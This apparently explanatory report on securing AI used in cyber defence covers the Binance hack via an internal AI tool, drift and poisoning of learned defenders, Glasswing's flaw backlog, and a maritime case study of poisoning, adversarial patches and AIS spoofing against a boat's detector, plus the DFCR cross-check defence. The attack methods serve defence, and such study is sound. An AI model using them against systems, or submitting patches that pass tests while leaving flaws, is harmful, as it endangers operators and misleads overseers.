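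The success measure also sets a low bar for the attacker, since taking over one machine counts even if the defender restores it moments later. The experiment used one simulated network and a defender with a fixed policy, so it doesn't show how a commercial product would perform. It also tested only whether an attacker could get past the defender, not whether one could take control of it.

However, the experiment points to a weakness that matters in live use. When H-MARL Expert finds malicious files on a machine, it restores the machine. An intruder who discovers a rule like this could deliberately set off false alarms so that the defence disrupts the network. Limiting how many actions the defence can take per hour reduces the damage. The intruder might try to use up the limit before the real attack, so the system should alert someone who can raise the limit when it is reached.

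The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows what can happen when an intruder gets hold of an organisation's own AI. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, calls it the biggest hack in crypto history and attributes it to North Koreans. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June. The attackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and eventually drained the money through a third engineer's.

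On October 20, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. In his view, the other steps needed no AI. They included a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

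Segal was an outside commentator, and his company sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls. The article doesn't identify the AI tool as a defending system, but such systems often have wider access than an ordinary office assistant, so the risk is at least as great. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance* reported that Binance responded by investing more in AI-enabled detection. Any new AI tools will need the same protection as the existing ones.

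Several precautions follow from this:

- Give the system a separate account for each kind of action, with no more access than that action needs.
- Check each command with simple software outside the AI model. If the rule is that the system may never isolate an intensive-care machine, a prompt injection that fools the model still won't get the command through.
- Send a record of its actions to a place where its own accounts can't change or delete anything.
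- Require two people to approve changes to its instructions, permissions or limits.
- Make sure staff can switch it off without using the network it defends.

People also need to feel safe reporting mistakes. Segal points out that an employee who ran a malicious file during a job interview may keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. He recommends promising in advance not to punish anyone for this. The same promise would help with stop rules, which depend on staff admitting that they approved a bad action.

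### Learning after deployment

A defending system can get worse even if nobody changes it. This is called drift, and it happens when the network, its users or its attackers no longer resemble the training data. Even if the error rate stays constant, false alarms can become a problem as traffic grows. If new records software increases a hospital's traffic from 1 million to 2 million harmless events a day, a false alarm rate of 0.001% will produce 20 false alarms a day instead of 10.

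Retraining on the live network is risky because reinforcement learning has to try actions to find out what they do, and a bad experiment can disconnect real people. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) tried to reduce the number of experiments needed. Their defender learns a "world model", which predicts what will happen on the network, and practises mostly on those predictions.

Training repeats four steps:

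1. The defender runs on copies of the network, and the system records its observations, actions and rewards.
2. The world model learns to predict these records.
3. Starting from recorded situations, the world model generates imaginary sequences of events.
4. The defender learns from the imaginary sequences, without touching the network.

An alert can come from an attacker, a user or the defender's own actions, so the world model keeps three separate summaries. The first covers what the defender's actions change, such as whether a machine is isolated. The second covers users' background activity, which the model predicts without using the defender's last action as an input. The third describes the attacker's recent behaviour, based on the defender's observations and actions. This separation should keep the system from attributing a drop in alerts to the defender's actions when the cause was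 lower user activity, for example at lunchtime.

Du and Kiekintveld trained the defender on eight copies of an eight-machine network with real software and simulated users. The defender chose an action every five seconds and lost points for intrusions and for disrupting users. The table shows the average number of points lost per eight-minute attack after three days of training. The cautious attacker leaves a machine when it suspects a decoy, while the bold one may continue.

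| Defender | Points lost, cautious attacker | Points lost, bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Without a separate summary of users | 62 | 48 |
| Without separate summaries of users or the attacker | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning method | 102 | 76 |
| IQN, another standard method | 118 | 84 |
| Fixed rules | 138 | 88 |
| Does nothing | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow. The comparison was not quite equal, because FOE-Dreamer also received data on the attacker's true actions during training, which no live network could provide. But the version with no attacker model didn't need this information and still did better than Rainbow, so the world model seems to account for part of the gain.

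The method still needs far too many experiments for a hospital. Eight networks running continuously for three days could produce up to about 415,000 decisions, and many of the early ones would be poor. The test network had no real users or attackers, although Du and Kiekintveld call it "operational". Both simulated attackers followed scripts, and the researchers excluded adaptive attackers and attacks on the defender's own model. The experiment shows that a defender can learn quickly on realistic machines, but it didn't test whether the defender can keep up with drift, because the network didn't change partway through.

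It is safer to keep the live version fixed and train its replacement on a copy of the network. This also makes poisoning harder. If a live system learned continuously, a patient intruder could increase suspicious traffic a little each week until the system classified it as normal. The replacement should repeat the old tests, observe for a time without acting, and take over when it performs better than the live version. Its count of correct actions starts again from zero, and staff should keep the previous version as a backup.

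Staff can notice drift by tracking how often they reject the system's suggestions and by regularly planting harmless test attacks. Begoli and colleagues also support having a person check a random sample of cases. The sample should include events the system ignored, because checking only its alarms would not reveal what it had stopped detecting.

### When detection outruns repair

A system that finds more problems than people can fix may add little security. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, is a large example. It gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom are volunteers, and tracks the flaws in a public ledger.

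*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of November 2, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%. The figures come from a review by the security company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger grew by 4,613 entries in the eight weeks to November 2, while the number marked fixed rose by only 15.

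The true repair rate is probably higher. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) lists 629 flaws as "patched upstream", about 12% of the 5,087 Anthropic had reported by then. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this number includes every flaw maintainers have released a repair for, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Even at 12%, most of the reported flaws had no repair.

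Anthropic warns that the 3,225 reports it sent directly to maintainers may include false positives, but someone still has to read them all. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports, Poireault writes. According to VulnCheck, 34 of them were public by early November. The curl project had rejected 19 of those as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, and had yet to assess the other nine.

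Maintainers will soon have less time to fix flaws before Anthropic may publish them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that this period will fall from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. According to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. That is a good reason to fix flaws faster, but volunteer maintainers won't have any more time to work on them.

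AI can also write repairs, but they need checking. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two 2026 models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom blocked every known way to exploit a flaw without also changing how the program worked. Some repairs passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place. The RvB system, which repeats the attack after every repair, did much better on its pharmacy program. Newer models may also do better, but a repair that only looks complete is dangerous because people stop worrying about the flaw.

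Before turning on a tool that finds flaws, an organisation should work out how many it can repair. If a hospital's tool confirms ten a week and the staff can fix four, the backlog will grow by more than 300 in a year. A tool that finds twenty a week would lengthen the list without making the hospital safer, unless it also helped staff pick the four that matter most. Staff may be able to block access to services with the remaining flaws until repairs are ready. They should also protect the list, since an intruder who reads it will know where to attack.

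## A worked case: defending a ship's perception system

A crewless ship relies on sensors and software to detect other vessels, so an attacker who deceives the software could stop the ship or cause a collision. In *Securing our oceans*, Tam describes an AI model that labelled a warship as a person after someone altered the image. Her team at the University of Plymouth attacked the perception system of a real boat, then designed and tested a defence.

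Bauza is an experimental uncrewed boat that can support the Royal Navy's anti-submarine work. People on shore control it over a satellite link. If the link fails, a program takes over and passes pictures from the front camera to an object detector. The boat stops if the detector finds an object and otherwise continues its mission. An attacker could therefore strand the boat by making the detector report an object that isn't there, or cause a collision by hiding a real object from the detector.

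### Finding the weaknesses with RedAI

Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, used Bauza to try out RedAI, a checklist for finding weaknesses in an AI system by attacking it. Walter and colleagues published the final version in September 2024. The checklist has five parts:

1. Agree with the owner on what the testers may attack, when, and whom to call if something goes wrong.
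2. Gather information about the sensors, software, training data and existing defences, and work out the likely threats.
3. Attack the system, and judge how likely and how harmful each attack would be.
4. Report the weaknesses and recommend fixes.
5. Check the fixes, and repeat the tests as new attacks appear.

By gathering information alone, the team found that the program had no defences against attacks on AI, didn't clean images before analysing them, and relied on a single kind of sensor. The team then tried or assessed four kinds of attack.

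| Attack | Finding | Recommended protection |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The boat behaved normally until a multicoloured flag came into view, then hit another vessel | Secure the training data; add other sensors |
| Small changes to the camera image | The detector's confidence in a boat fell from 0.82 to below 0.3, so it no longer reported the boat | Restrict physical access; clean the images |
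| Patch, a printed pattern that confuses the detector | A patch added digitally to a picture hid a vessel | Add other sensors; train on examples of patches |
| Copying the model | Unlikely to succeed while the boat is at sea | Limit who can see the model's answers |

Walter and colleagues considered small image changes less practical than patches. An attacker would have to alter live video on board, and someone with that much access would probably find it easier to take control of the boat. To use a patch, the attacker only has to place it where the camera will see it.

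A patch or a poisoned camera model leaves a ship's radar echo unchanged, so the team recommended adding other sensors. These wouldn't protect the control centre on shore or the computers used to develop the model, where the team's poisoning software got past Windows 11's antivirus. Walter, Vineetha Harish and colleagues (2025) cover these wider risks in *Visualisation of cyber vulnerabilities in maritime human-autonomy teaming technology* by testing the vessel, the control centre and the AI together.

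### Cross-checking the camera, radar and identification signals

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) describes the defence that followed, Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR). DFCR compares camera data with radar and with the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signals in which ships broadcast their name, type, size and position. AIS has no built-in security, so false signals are fairly easy to send.

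The team used RedAI again on a basic version that combined the three sources. They found that an attacker could still fool it by sending a tanker's AIS signal from a buoy's position, because the buoy gave the radar and camera something to detect, so they added a check on size.

The finished system uses three copies of a small object detector, YOLOv8, one each for the camera picture, the radar screen and the AIS display. The team trained them on hand-labelled data that Bauza collected off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. Each detector reports an object's type, its position in the picture and a confidence from 0 to 1. Every detected object, or "contact", then goes through three checks:

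- The multisensor check looks for a matching contact from the other sources.
- The position check tests whether the matching contacts are in the same place. A 3 × 3 matrix, called a homography, converts a position on the radar screen to one in the camera picture. The system allows for some error in the result.
- The metadata check compares the ship's size according to AIS with the size of its radar echo. A support vector machine, a fairly simple kind of classifier, decides whether the two are plausible together.

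Each check raises or lowers the detector's confidence by a fixed amount. The final score is

C = min(1, max(0, C₀ + δ₁s₁ + δ₂s₂ + δ₃s₃))

where C₀ is the detector's original confidence and δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the amounts for the three checks. Each s is +1 if the contact passes that check and −1 if it fails. The min and max keep the score between 0 and 1.

Walter and colleagues leave the amounts to the developer but give an increase of 0.3 as an example. Suppose all three amounts are 0.3 and a false AIS signal produces a contact with 0.75 confidence. Neither the radar nor the camera shows anything there, so the contact fails every check. The table compares this contact with a false signal placed over a buoy and with a real boat.

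| | Lone false signal | False tanker signal over a buoy | Real boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| After the multisensor check | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| After the position check | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After the metadata check | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The lone signal loses all its credibility, but the false tanker keeps a score of 0.70 because the two checks it passed outweigh the size check it failed. A developer worried about this attack could make δ₃ much larger. With δ₃ at 0.8, the false tanker would score 0.20.

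These figures come from limiting the score to between 0 and 1 after every check, as the team's published algorithm does. The formula applies the limits only once, at the end, which would give the false tanker 1.00 instead of 0.70, or 0.55 instead of 0.20. Anyone building the system needs to choose between the two versions before setting the amounts.

### How much the defence reduced the loss

The team measured "loss", which is how far a confidence score is from the correct score of 1 for a real contact or 0 for a false one. A confidence of 0.7 in a false contact is an error of 0.7, or 0.49 when squared. The table shows the average squared error, so lower numbers are better.

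| Test | Detectors alone | With DFCR | Reduction with DFCR | Reduction with a standard defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% | Not tested |
| Small image changes aimed at radar and AIS detectors | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 61% (JPEG compression) |
| Patch aimed at the camera detector | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | 22% (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | Not tested |
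| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | Not tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | Not tested |

Walter and colleagues summarise these results as reductions of "up to" 35% for image changes and 100% for patches and false signals. "Up to" matters most for the false signals, because the 100% applies only when there is a single false contact. With three false contacts, DFCR lowered the average confidence in them from 0.80 to 0.69, so a typical one would still look real to an operator. Walter and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that, when there are several, a false radar contact and a false AIS contact can confirm each other.

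The perfect result against patches is also less general than it sounds, because it comes from the easiest case for a cross-check. The attack affected only the camera, so the other two sources showed nothing at the false object's supposed location. The result does show an advantage over adversarial training, which is meant to correct the camera detector without outside information.

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from a picture, worked better than DFCR against image changes. But its results varied more, it can erase small, distant boats, and it can't stop false radio signals. Walter and colleagues suggest that developers could combine DFCR with standard defences, which seems sensible given these results.

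### What the defence costs in normal use

Without an attack, DFCR raised the average confidence in real contacts from 0.62 to 0.75. Walter and colleagues report that it didn't reduce ordinary accuracy, because it doesn't change the detectors. Adversarial training, by contrast, made the camera detector slightly less accurate.

But the scores became more spread out, and the published range implies that at least one real contact scored about 0.23 or less, which the average doesn't show. The team had initially set the detectors to ignore anything below 0.3, so a program that applied the same limit to the DFCR score would have ignored that contact. The test included only real contacts and didn't count missed vessels, so it can't show the full loss of accuracy.

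Many small boats don't have to carry AIS, so a developer has to keep the system from penalising a fishing boat for not sending a signal. DFCR also took about 0.28 seconds to run, compared with 0.10 for the detectors alone, which could be a problem on a less powerful computer.

### Attacks missing from the tests

All the attacks in the 2025 experiments made the system detect something that wasn't there. None hid a real vessel, although hiding one is how an attacker would cause a collision. The team also left out poisoning, the attack that had worked best at sea. They expect cross-checking to help against both hidden vessels and poisoning.

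The score could be wrong for a hidden vessel. Suppose a patch hides a boat from the camera, and the boat has no AIS. Its radar contact starts with a confidence of 0.70, but neither of the other sources matches it. If the contact fails all three checks, its score falls to 0, even though the boat is real and may be in the way.

DFCR displays low-scoring contacts instead of deleting them, so a human operator could still investigate. An autopilot that treated a low score as open water would be dangerous. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of defences against hostile uncrewed boats, treats a radar contact without a camera match as grounds for an alarm. A ship could use the same rule for avoiding collisions and keep the DFCR score as a separate warning of possible deception.

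The tests also didn't include an adaptive attacker. The researchers designed the image changes and patches to fool the detectors, not to get past the three checks. An attacker who knew about the checks would try to create matching contacts.

### What the sea trials add

The team demonstrated attacks and defences at sea, but the percentages come from controlled experiments with data recorded by Bauza. They don't measure how often DFCR would stop an attack on a working ship.

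The trials are more useful for showing which attacks are practical. In the poisoning test, bright flags worked from further away than camouflage patterns, and larger ones also had a longer range. The attack was more reliable with the sun behind the boat. Salt and water drops on the camera housing weakened both the attack and the detector. The team also tried to fool the detector by changing a single pixel, a method known from laboratory work on low-resolution pictures. It had less effect on images from Bauza's sharper camera.

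These findings fit with *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023), an earlier study by the Plymouth team, which found that attacks have different effects at sea than in laboratories. But the team didn't measure the effects of sunlight, spray and patch size separately, so a developer can't use the results to predict when an attack will work.

Bad weather can also help the attacker. In Reifschneider's simulations, glare and spray made patches up to 22 percentage points more likely to hide a boat. Weather may affect the two attacks differently because the poisoned model had to recognise a flag, which spray makes harder, whereas anything that obscures a boat helps a patch hide it. Reifschneider added the patches and weather digitally, so this explanation needs testing at sea.

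### When several sensors are wrong together

Cross-checking works best when the sensors fail independently. DFCR's sensors are separate, but it combines the camera, radar and AIS displays into a single image before the detectors read it. An attacker who could alter that image could affect all three at once. The image-change test came close to this by targeting the radar and AIS detectors together, and DFCR still gave the false contacts an average confidence of 0.54. Reading data directly from each sensor would remove this shared weak point.

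Walter and colleagues assume that radar is very hard to deceive. Basels (2025) provides some support for this, having tested attacks on a real ship's navigation system and found manipulating its sensors "not trivial", partly because access to its network didn't give an attacker full control. But a physical object can deceive sensors without access to the network. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 3D-printed object that fooled a road vehicle's camera and laser scanner together, and a later study that used one object against camera, laser and radar. Ships' sensors work over much longer distances, so the same methods might not work on them.

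How a system combines its sensors also affects how well it resists attacks. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that blend camera and radar data. Attacks on the camera alone seriously reduced their performance because the systems depended heavily on the camera's detailed pictures. DFCR keeps the detectors separate until the checks, so disagreements between them remain visible. Its weakness is that it must first match the right contacts. *NavEYE* (2026), which combines the same three sources, uses several tests to match contacts because a single coordinate conversion has limits.

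A ship's sensors can disagree even when nobody is attacking that ship. GPS interference is widespread, and *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) measures it across global shipping. A nearby vessel that receives a false GPS position will broadcast that position over AIS. DFCR could then correctly treat the broadcast as unreliable, but the vessel would still be nearby.

The opposite problem is a disguised boat on which every sensor agrees. Attackers in the Red Sea have used fishing boats as camouflage. The camera shows a fishing boat and the radar confirms a small vessel, so there is no mismatch for DFCR to find. Reifschneider therefore compares the type of vessel in the picture with its movement on radar. In simulations, a check on how fast a supposed pleasure boat approached the protected site flagged 94% to 95% of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots. When the method also checked the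 boat's overall speed, it flagged 12.3% of harmless pleasure boats, compared with 4.9% of all harmless traffic. That might be too many false alarms for a busy marina. The study added simulated attacks to AIS tracks instead of using radar data, so performance with real radar could be worse.

### Systems with only one kind of input

DFCR needs at least two sources to compare. A camera-only system can instead compare an object's appearance with its movement across the picture, but Reifschneider points out that an attack on the camera may corrupt both.

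Another option is to look for signs of manipulation in the single source. *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, from City St George's, describes a detector for attacks on a spacecraft's camera system that was 96.3% accurate on realistic images. Such a detector may be useful where adding another sensor is impractical. But if attacks are rare, most alarms could again be false, and detecting an attack doesn't give the spacecraft a correct position.

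Some systems that seem to have only one kind of input can be given a second. The hospital's alert tool, for example, might read logs only from the computers it protects. An intruder who controls one of those computers can alter its logs, but usually can't alter the firewall's records of its connections. Comparing the two would apply DFCR's main idea, as long as the intruder can't change both and a missing record is treated as a reason to investigate.

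## How security practitioners assess and adopt these frameworks

The Plymouth team that wrote RedAI also ran its trial on Bauza. The trial showed that the checklist can uncover real weaknesses, but a team that knew less about attacks on AI might have found fewer. Anyone choosing a framework needs to know who tried it, how, and what they measured.

### Five ways to assess a framework

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
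|---|---|---|
| Demonstration by the authors | The framework works at least once, in expert hands | Whether anyone else could use it |
| Expert panel | Obvious errors and gaps | Whether the framework works in practice |
| Questionnaire on usefulness and ease of use | Whether people are willing to use it, and what puts them off | Whether they would use it well |
| Independent use by several teams | Whether different people reach similar results | Whether those results prevent attacks |
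| Comparison of outcomes | Whether organisations that use it suffer less harm | The reason, if the organisations also differ in other ways |

*FRAME* (2025) ranks possible attacks on an AI system by likelihood and impact. In a demonstration, developers and researchers who worked closely with six real systems, including a malware classifier for email, answered questions about them, and FRAME produced a ranked list of attacks for each system. Three specialists in attacks on AI then judged whether the lists were accurate, relevant and complete.

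Using six working systems makes this a stronger demonstration than a single invented example. The panel is weaker evidence because the three specialists discussed each system and filled in one questionnaire together, so the result is closer to one opinion than three. They also saw FRAME's lists before judging them, and people can easily agree with a plausible list without noticing what is missing. Having them write their own lists first would have been a harder test.

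Many questionnaires draw on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people use new technology. According to *We Really Need the Help of AI* (Slavova and Zhauniarovich, 2025), the theory holds that use depends mainly on whether people believe the technology is useful and easy to use. Critics find this too simple because it leaves out training, trust, risk and the influence of colleagues. For example, someone may find a framework useful and easy to use but never use it because nobody else in the department does.

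*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes more probing questions. It concerns independent checks on AI in general, but its questions also suit security frameworks. They cover which kinds of AI a framework fits, how much expertise it requires, what mistakes a user could make, how serious those mistakes would be and how easily the user could recover. The questions about mistakes matter most in security, because a team that overlooks a threat may not find out until someone exploits it.

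If several teams use the framework separately on the same system, assessors can compare the results. Suppose one team finds 12 threats and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. Together they have found 16. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so it may find about half of all threats. Its 10 would then be half of a total of about 20:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

That leaves about four threats that neither team found. The estimate assumes every threat is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to miss the same difficult ones, so the true number is probably higher.

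Comparing outcomes is the only method that measures what a security team wants, but it requires many organisations. Suppose 10% of organisations have a serious breach each year, and a framework halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to follow about 435 organisations that use the framework and 435 that don't for a year. They would also have to assign the framework at random, because organisations that volunteer may already have better security. A cheaper substitute is a cyber range exercise in which some teams prepare with the framework and others without it.

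### Frameworks that practitioners have rated

In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners about ML-On-Rails, their own framework for protecting a machine-learning model in live use. Its four safeguards check that each input is valid, flag data unlike the training data, detect adversarial attacks and explain the model's answers. The framework reports results with web server status codes. Code 200 means success, and code 500 can mean an invalid input or an attack.

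The survey was anonymous and unpaid, and took about 25 minutes. The researchers recruited through their contacts, LinkedIn, Reddit and mailing lists. Of the 85 people who agreed to take part, 33 finished, and 30 of those had relevant experience. They included 17 software engineers, 14 data scientists and 13 researchers, and some had more than one role. Three had never deployed a machine-learning system.

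The questions covered the respondents' background, their problems with machine learning and the features they wanted. Respondents also looked at an example of ML-On-Rails. They judged how well it handled bad inputs, unfamiliar data and attacks, as well as how easy it was to use and how clear its messages were. The table shows how many people named each problem among their top five with live models.

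| Problem | Respondents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Silent failure, where the model is wrong but gives no warning | 19 |
| Data unlike the training data | 17 |
| Lack of transparency and explanations | 17 |
| Unpredictable output | 15 |
| Uncertainty about the model's answers | 12 |
| Adversarial attacks | 9 |

Abdelkader and colleagues concluded that a standard protocol like theirs can make such systems more robust. The answers show demand for clearer warnings, but respondents only saw an example and didn't run the software. They were also more interested in everyday failures than in attacks, so their approval of the whole package is weak evidence about its attack detector.

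The low figure for attacks may be misleading, because a successful evasion attack is a silent failure. The most common way to discover that a model wasn't working was user feedback, which 19 people relied on, but an attacker whose malware gets past a detector won't report the error.

The status codes also carry a risk that a questionnaire could easily miss. An attacker who can see the code for a detected attack can keep changing the input until the code disappears. A developer could avoid this by sending the detailed code only to the security team.

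Ratings are more informative when practitioners compare several frameworks. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners rated three methods of listing the threats to a system that includes generative AI. One of them, M3, scored highest on every question and did especially well at finding threats specific to generative AI. Practitioners thought it would take relatively little effort to use regularly, but they still wanted checklists and short training sessions.

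All three methods scored lowest on threats that arise from how people and technology work together. The researchers also compared each method's threats with a list from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses. None of the methods found any threat in the category "excessive agency", which covers AI systems with more permissions or independence than they need. This may be the most important category for a defending system that can disconnect machines. A team that picked M3 for its ratings would have to add excessive agency threats separately.

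### What 12 approvals out of 15 can prove

Suppose 12 of 15 experts approve of a framework. That is 80%, but another 15 experts might have answered differently. A standard way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who approved, n is the number of experts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 15, the interval runs from about 55% to 93%, so support among experts in general could be anywhere from a narrow majority to near-unanimity. If 120 of 150 experts approved, the interval would narrow to between 73% and 86%.

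Small panels are even worse at choosing between frameworks. If 12 of 15 experts approve of one framework and 9 of another 15 approve of its rival, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 43% of the time.

The interval also assumes that the experts are a random sample, but most panels consist of contacts and volunteers. Suppose 60% of all practitioners like a framework, and those who like it are three times as likely to answer a survey about it. Then about 82% of the answers will be favourable:

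(0.6 × 3) ÷ (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 82%

A bigger survey with the same bias would give a more precise wrong answer.

Expert approval is a reason to try the framework, though even unanimous approval wouldn't show that it prevents breaches. Experts can recognise a missing step or an impractical demand, but they have rarely seen how similar organisations fare with and without a given framework.

Since experts are hard to recruit, some researchers are testing whether language models can stand in for them. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) includes a survey on AI adoption in security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks. The human respondents were two managers, two analysts and two specialists, from centres with 9 to 25 staff. The survey was meant to test whether language models could reproduce individual experts' answers and how the experts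 differed.

Six people are too few to settle that. If a model matched all six on a yes-or-no question, its true rate of agreement with such experts could still be as low as 61%, at the 95% confidence level. A thousand simulated answers would make the confidence interval look very narrow but add no experience from real practitioners. Simulated experts may be more useful for finding confusing questions before a survey goes to real experts.

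### What practitioners asked NIST to change

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which lists security outcomes for organisations that use AI or face attackers who use it, has had a much larger review. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft, in writing and at a workshop in January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in August, lists the main themes from government, industry and academia, including governance, consistent terms, and guidance that stays useful as AI changes.

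Participants supported the Profile, according to NIST. They thought it filled a gap and was on track to give different industries a consistent vocabulary for AI. They asked for practical resources, especially for smaller organisations, along with worked examples, more on AI agents and help with testing. But they asked NIST to avoid guidance so specific that it would soon go out of date. NIST could keep the Profile general and put the examples in a separate document that it updates more often.

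The table lists the main difficulties and the changes NIST preferred in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April working session and in a second essay for the May 12 session.

| Difficulty | NIST's preferred change | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear priority levels | Remove them | Small teams lose an easy starting point |
| The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" | Say that NIST identified nothing specific to AI | Teams still have to decide which ordinary practices they need |
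| Unclear duties of developers, deployers and users | Add a list of typical roles | The roles may not match an organisation's real jobs |
| Too little on AI suppliers | Add a section on them | The document gets longer |
| Content locked in a PDF | Add an Excel workbook | It would arrive only with the final version |

Removing the priorities would have the largest effect. Commenters wanted clearer definitions and an explanation of why the same outcome could have different priorities in different focus areas. NIST argues that organisations differ, that priorities would soon become outdated, and that they could conflict with those in its other profiles. A low rating could also make it harder for a security team to justify spending on something its own organisation considers critical.

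These are good reasons, but they mostly help organisations with enough staff to set their own priorities. The small hospital planned to start with the Defend outcomes rated 1, but the final Profile may not have ratings. NIST also considered marking how much AI changes each outcome, on a scale of minimal, significant and substantial. With that scale, a busy team of two could see where their existing security plan needs the most revision, and NIST would not have to rank outcomes by importance.

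The list of roles would separate those who build an AI system, those who deploy it, those with legal and management authority over it, and those who use it. An organisation could then show an auditor that someone is responsible for each outcome. For the hospital, the vendor would be the developer and the hospital's managers would handle governance. The two security staff would both deploy and use the system, so they could easily end up checking their own work.

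Commenters disagreed about an "AI bill of materials", a list of what went into an AI product. Some thought auditors needed one, while others thought the standards and tools weren't ready. NIST preferred to include the list and suggested 14 possible items for it, such as the sources of the training data, known limitations and test results. Such a list could help the hospital find out whether its vendor trained the alert tool on networks like the hospital's.

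NIST (2026) also received many comments about AI agents and zero trust, the principle that a system should verify every request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. Responsibility for errors was still unsettled. In its slides for the May 12 session, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST asked participants how organisations divide this responsibility among developers, deployers and users, and whether anyone else shares it.

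This review is good evidence about whether people can understand the Profile, but weaker evidence about whether they can use it. People can comment on a document without having applied it, and workshop attendees probably care more about the subject than most people do. NIST could learn more by asking several hospitals to apply the same draft to the same alert tool and comparing their plans.

### Using AI for security and securing AI

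An organisation can adopt AI tools for security work, such as sorting alerts, or it can adopt defences for its own AI, such as screening training data. A bank that used many AI tools for security work but did nothing to protect its own models could reasonably answer either yes or no if a survey asked whether it used "AI security". Such a survey could therefore show high adoption even if few organisations protected their models.

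Fear of attackers who use AI is a separate concern. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) cites interviews by Mirsky and colleagues in which 22 organisations considered 24 of 33 techniques for attacking with AI a significant threat. An organisation with that worry might buy an AI tool to detect intruders, which would give it one more AI system to protect.

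### Who adopts defences for AI?

The first interviews found that practitioners were poorly prepared for attacks on AI. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, which worried most about poisoning attacks. Most of their machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. In 2021, Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and found signs of simple real-world attacks on AI. Many of the practitioners didn't clearly distinguish attacks on AI from ordinary security problems.

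The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues covered 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries. About 82% said they knew about machine learning, but only 35% said they knew about security and 29% about attacks on machine learning. The 32-question survey included a made-up attack to check whether people were answering carefully.

Some respondents had experienced evasion or poisoning, but they were generally more concerned about ordinary threats such as stolen access and botnets. Neither an organisation's size nor its years of using machine learning predicted whether it had faced attacks on its AI. Organisations that had faced or expected such attacks differed from the others in how many defences they had.

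The simplest explanation is that people adopt defences once they feel threatened. The causation could also run the other way, since an organisation with more monitoring will notice more attacks. Refusing a defence can be sensible. When respondents called an attack irrelevant, it was often because their use of the model made it infeasible. For instance, a company whose model never receives data from outsiders has less reason to defend against evasion.

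Nine other people looked at the questionnaire but declined to take part because they lacked knowledge or experience of the subject or thought it didn't apply to them, so the survey may overstate awareness. One of the two lead authors also worked for QuantPi, a company that tests AI models. The survey is still by far the largest of the studies discussed here, but it predates the spread of language-model agents, so its figures may be out of date.

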